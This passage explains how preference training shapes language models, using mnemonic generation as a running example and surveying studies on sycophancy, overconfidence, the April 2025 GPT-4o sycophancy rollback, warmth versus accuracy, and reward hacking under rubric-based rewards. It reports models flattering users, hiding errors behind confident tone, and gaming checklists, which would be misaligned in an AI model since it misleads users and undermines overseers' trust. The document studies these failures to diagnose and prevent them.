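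The app would also need to test the link. It could show students a mnemonic with the definition removed and ask them to choose the word's meaning from four options. Mnemonics that relied on "be" or "Ben Franklin" for "benevolent" should do badly on this test.

Developers would then train four versions of the same fine-tuned model. One would learn from the link test alone, and the other three would add simplicity, imageability, or both. The link would have to meet a minimum standard in every version, and simplicity would count only as met or not met. Each version should learn from the same number of pairs, and developers should repeat each training run several times to separate real effects from chance.

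A fifth version should be trained only to imitate the human writer. Matching the 889 mnemonics in SMART's fine-tuning set would cost $2,667 at $3 each. The SMART team paid its students a similar total. If imitation works as well as preference training, a developer may not need separate ratings of simplicity and imageability.

For the final test, students would learn new words with mnemonics from all five versions, assigned at random. The main result should be recall a week later, because success within a session predicts lasting memory poorly. In Attygalle and colleagues' study, recall without pictures fell from 82% to 29% over a week. Reliably detecting an improvement from 30% to 40% would take about 360 answers per version, or 36 students each learning ten words from every version. Twice as many students would allow for dropouts and for differences between words.

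The app could also add generated pictures to half of the mnemonics from each version. If imageability training improves recall only when there is no picture, an app that already shows pictures has little reason to collect imageability ratings. If the training raises the experts' scores but doesn't improve recall with or without pictures, developers should stop using imageability as a training signal for vocabulary.

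## How the choice of dimensions changes what the model does

A developer who trains on simplicity and imageability has at least named the qualities she wants. Most preference data comes from raters who pick the better of two outputs by their own standards, and the model learns those standards even though nobody wrote them down.

### What "better" contains

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to recover these standards from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of votes between two models' answers. They kept 18,319 votes on single answers in English, leaving out ties. They gave GPT-4o each question, both answers and the vote, and had it list likely reasons for the choice. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which they also used GPT-4o to group. The 21 groups that applied to at least 1% of the votes covered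 more than 89% of those preferences.

| Category | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Conciseness | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
| Engagement | 11% |
| Innovation | 5% |

GPT-4o gave two reasons for most votes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The voters gave no reasons, and the prompt asked GPT-4o for stylistic ones, which may have lowered the share for accuracy. As a check, 50 people looked at a sample of the votes and chose from a list of possible reasons. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, but they too were guessing why someone else had voted that way.

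Simple language comes under conciseness and visual imagery comes under clarity, so neither simplicity nor imageability has its own category. When Vodrahalli and colleagues trained two small models with DPO on the conciseness votes alone, answers became 60% shorter. A developer who used those votes to get simpler keywords would probably get shorter mnemonics instead. Across all the categories, training on one category's votes clearly improved the intended quality in only about 40% of cases. Some categories had few examples, and a quality such as accuracy may be hard to teach this way.

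The choice of category also changes which model looks best. GPT-4 ranked first across all votes, but on the conciseness votes GPT-3.5 ranked first and GPT-4 third. Google's PaLM 2 ranked sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness.

### What a model learns from general approval

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model learns from unspecific ratings. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM, the dataset that Raj used to calibrate raters. One version learned from everyone's pooled preferences with ordinary DPO, and the other also learned a short code for each person. Two years after giving the original ratings, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk to both versions, the original Llama model, and a model whose prompt described the participant. They did not know which model was which.

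Participants chose the personalized model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the personalized model 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on people's preferences in general.

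Part of the trained models' advantage came from their longer answers. Their first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, and every extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 57%. At that rate, the 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, while the total increase over the original model was 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the personalized one. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the personalized model kept a clear advantage, but the pooled model lost much more of its lead. The original study had asked models to stay under 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings, yet training still made the answers longer.

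GPT-5.4 also scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy here means flattery and excessive agreement, and relationship-seeking means acting like a friend rather than a tool. The last column adjusts for length and the other traits.

| Trait | Change in the trained models | Rating points for each extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
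| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of where the higher ratings came from. Greater specificity accounts for about 2.2 points, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for about 1.8. These are correlations, and influence can go in both directions. In conversations with real people, a more sycophantic message from either side predicted a more sycophantic reply from the other. Still, a developer who looked only at the overall ratings would have counted the increased sycophancy as an improvement.

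### Confidence that hides mistakes

A single score can also give too little weight to a quality that people care about. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of people rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the prompt lowered it much less.

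Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. They checked a sample of the answers themselves and found that raters missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident. Perceived quality correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), so training on overall quality could push a model away from simple language. But raters may have had some reason to favour complex answers, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in them.

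In 2023, the evidence that preference training makes models more assertive was only preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which had extensive preference training, sounded more confident than other models whose answers got the same quality scores. Later work supports the link. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) cites Leng and colleagues' finding that standard reward models favour answers expressing high confidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and automatic judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. When judging vague or jargon-filled answers, their choices differed from human preferences more than half the time.

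*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, which can include more than preference training. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but the usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy worsened by 13.1%. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reinforcement learning from human feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also made misleading language more common, including an increase of about 9.8% in weasel words on political questions.

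One remedy is to also reward the model for judging its confidence well. *Rewarding Doubt* has the model state its confidence, checks the answer, and calculates a reward from both. It uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward when the model states its confidence honestly. A simple example is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it always states 60% confidence, and 0.40 if it always claims to be certain.

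### Why unscored qualities change

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for what happens to a quality that the reward doesn't mention. Let $g$ be any such quality, and let $\pi$ be the best policy for the reward $r$ under the usual drift penalty. In the notation used for DPO, the average of $g$ changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

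If outputs of the starting model with more of $g$ also tend to have high values of $e^{r/\beta}$, the covariance on the right is positive and training increases $g$. If the covariance is negative, training reduces $g$.

Rewarding one dimension can greatly change another, as the three invented mnemonics show. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, the reward is simplicity alone, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy then writes A 94.6% of the time, as the simplicity expert did earlier. Average imageability falls from 0.53 to 0.22, even though the reward doesn't penalize vivid scenes. If the simpler mnemonics had also been more vivid, the same reward would have raised imageability.

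Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour sycophancy, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several replies from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others, as the theory predicts.

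They also calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing replies that stops agreement from rising. If the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is twice as high for agreeing replies as for other replies and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. The reward for everything else stays the same. They have not yet tested this penalty in training, and it requires a reliable agreement detector, which the policy might learn to evade.

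### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

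Adding a reward can make a model favor flattery even if the main reward still scores replies the same way. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has a weight of $1 - w$, the totals are $0.7 - 0.2w$ and $0.6 + 0.3w$, so the flattering reply scores higher once $w$ is above 0.2. OpenAI has not published the real weights or a separate test of each change, so its explanation remains an early assessment.

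No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The updated model did well on the standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. It then began adding sycophancy tests to the process.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that even desirable qualities such as being supportive can have side effects, and that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

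### Three explanations for a side effect

When training on one quality makes another worse, the two may truly conflict, they may only be correlated in the training data, or one of them may have been measured badly. Each explanation can be tested and calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What it would mean for mnemonics | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Real trade-off | No simple keyword for this word suggests a vivid scene | Training on both qualities with varied examples still can't improve both |
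| Correlated shortcut | Simple, vivid mnemonics are possible, but the data contain few | The loss disappears when the data vary the two qualities independently |
| Poor measurement | Raters mistake short explanations for simple ones | Better raters or measures give a different result |

Poor measurement probably explains the preference for confident answers. Hosking and colleagues checked the facts carefully and found errors raters had missed. A model can sound confident without being wrong, so this isn't a real trade-off. The preference for longer answers is harder to classify, because extra length can contain useful detail. Planorama's users showed that surface cues, such as the number of steps in a plan, can influence votes more than they influence results.

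### Warmth and accuracy

The most disputed case concerns friendliness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging in size from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They then asked the models factual questions, including some on medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

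The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for the increase, 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. After adjusting for answer length, a gap of 7.0 points remained. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style caused the extra errors.

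Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reached a different conclusion using a different control. They fine-tuned three models on three versions of 15,870 conversations of the same kind. One version kept the original replies, one made every reply warm, and one adapted the tone to the subject. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

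| Test | Original replies | All warm | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, so tone can't be the main cause here. Both studies may still be right about the models they used. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their three largest models, while Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used only small ones, which may suffer more from training on unfamiliar data. The original replies also came from ChatGPT as it was when users shared them, and may have been worse than what newer models would write. The cold replies had been rewritten by GPT-4o.

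The studies don't disagree about how models respond to users who suggest wrong answers. In the second study's sycophancy test, the original models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time, so warmth could raise that rate only slightly.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Training for warmth on these examples lowered accuracy on the three tests in the table by only 0.6 points on average. Training on similar questions may have hidden some harm, but a model can evidently be warm and still answer correctly.

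Models trained to adapt their tone were more honest under pressure than models trained to be warm. The test measures whether a model contradicts what it otherwise states to be true when a prompt gives it a reason to. After warm training on the smaller set, the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. With an adapted tone, which was direct for mathematics, firm when users were wrong and warm for emotional support, the changes were −8, +20 and −6. The adapted version also scored higher in all three models trained on the larger set. The test has only 125 questions, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, but the adapted version did better in all six comparisons.

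The loss of honesty seems to come more from a shortcut the models learned from correlations in the data than from a fixed trade-off with warmth, because changing where the data used warmth reduced the loss. That change may also have reduced empathy, since the uniformly warm models had the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Poor measurement probably doesn't explain the original result, because human raters had confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer. The metric Ibrahim and colleagues used to measure warmth agreed with people only 31% of the time about which of two replies was more empathetic, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but warmth and empathy are not quite the same thing.

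### Compassion after helpfulness training

Training on a dataset can also have a side effect that the dataset's label doesn't suggest. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests and answers, which they called helpfulness data, and another on 5,000 programming tasks. An AI judge scored the models' answers to questions involving animal welfare.

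The starting model scored 60.2% on the English test, and helpfulness training lowered this to 35.7%. The test had only 30 questions, but the drop is too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 33 points. The model trained on programming scored 65.2%, which is not clearly different from the starting model's score. The helpfulness model also did worse than the programming model on questions in other languages.

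The cause is less certain, because each kind of training used only one dataset and the two datasets differ in more than their subject. The style of the answers could be responsible, rather than helpfulness as such. Seawell and colleagues repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning and a second helpfulness dataset, and the model trained on programming again did better, by 30.3% to 15.4%. But both models scored far below the starting model, which got about 44% on the same mixture of languages, so programming data didn't always protect compassion.

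These results don't show that a helpful answer must lack compassion. A direct test would be to add compassionate answers to the helpfulness data and check whether the trained model's answers are both helpful and compassionate. Human raters should also judge a sample, since one AI model did all the scoring.

### Few broad dimensions or many narrow ones

Developers could respond to side effects by adding a dimension for every quality they care about. Narrow dimensions leave raters less room to interpret the question differently and make problems easier to find. For example, answers to a separate question about imageability showed that SMART's mnemonics were hard to picture, which its merged score could not show.

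However, people don't always judge narrow qualities separately. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, although neither should depend on the prompt. The raters' poor overall impression had apparently affected their other judgements. Asking different people about each quality, as in the proposed mnemonic experiment, reduces this problem but costs more.

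Each added dimension also needs a weight and enough ratings to train on, and it creates more conflicts, as in the HelpSteer data. Some additions may be unnecessary because training on one quality can improve another. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, training on toxicity alone also raised emotional awareness.

A broad question lets raters object to faults the developer didn't anticipate, which no list of dimensions can do as well. Someone comparing two whole mnemonics can reject one for being offensive, confusing or far too long. But raters can also reward flattery, and their votes don't record why they chose as they did.

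### Scoring by checklist

Since 2025, researchers have taken narrow dimensions further by writing a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the checklist from a question and a reference answer. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and gives it a weight. A judge model then decides which items an answer satisfies. The usual reward, as given in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is

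$$R(x,y) = \frac{w_1 s_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K s_K(x,y)}{w_1 + \dots + w_K}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $k$ and 0 otherwise.

A checklist for a mnemonic might give 3 points for a keyword that sounds like the word, 3 for a clear link to the meaning, 2 for a simpler keyword, 1 for a scene that is easy to picture and 1 for containing nothing offensive. A mnemonic that fails only on simplicity gets 8 of the 10 points, a score of 0.8. One that is offensive and hard to picture but passes everything else gets the same score.

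*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a statistical model related to the one Planorama's developers used. It estimates an answer's overall quality from which items the answer passes and fails, giving more weight to items that separate good answers from bad ones. A 4-billion-parameter language model trained this way satisfied more criteria than one trained with ordinary GRPO, by an average of 1.7 points across four test sets. The approach suits items that all reflect one underlying quality, but a rule against offensive mnemonics may deserve a heavy weight even if it has little to do with the other items.

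Training on checklists can be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), each prompt had about seven yes-or-no items, and the judge cost about $12 for a whole training run. The average score on 81 prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This probably overstates the gain somewhat, because the researchers used the same prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions of the model.

A higher checklist score doesn't always mean a better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with checklists and a strong judge. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

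The checklists mostly rewarded including particular points, so even a judge that read the answers correctly could give a high score to a model that covered them all but had become less precise, less relevant and more long-winded. The large gap between judgments made with and without a checklist shows how much the checklists left out. Judges without a checklist may overlook medical details that a doctor would want, so their verdict isn't final either.

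Researchers have proposed two kinds of fix. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the checklist at every training step, so that the model can't keep optimizing the same items. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for finding and correcting faults in the checklist before training. Correcting the checklist addresses the cause more directly, because leaving items out at random can't add a missing one.

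A developer can also keep some qualities out of training and use them only as checks. For mnemonics, she could train on the link to the meaning, the simplicity of the keyword and the vividness of the scene, and only measure length and offensiveness. Students who haven't seen the checklist could then compare whole mnemonics from the old and new models. If the new model scores higher on all three trained qualities but students prefer the old model's mnemonics, she should ask them why before training further.
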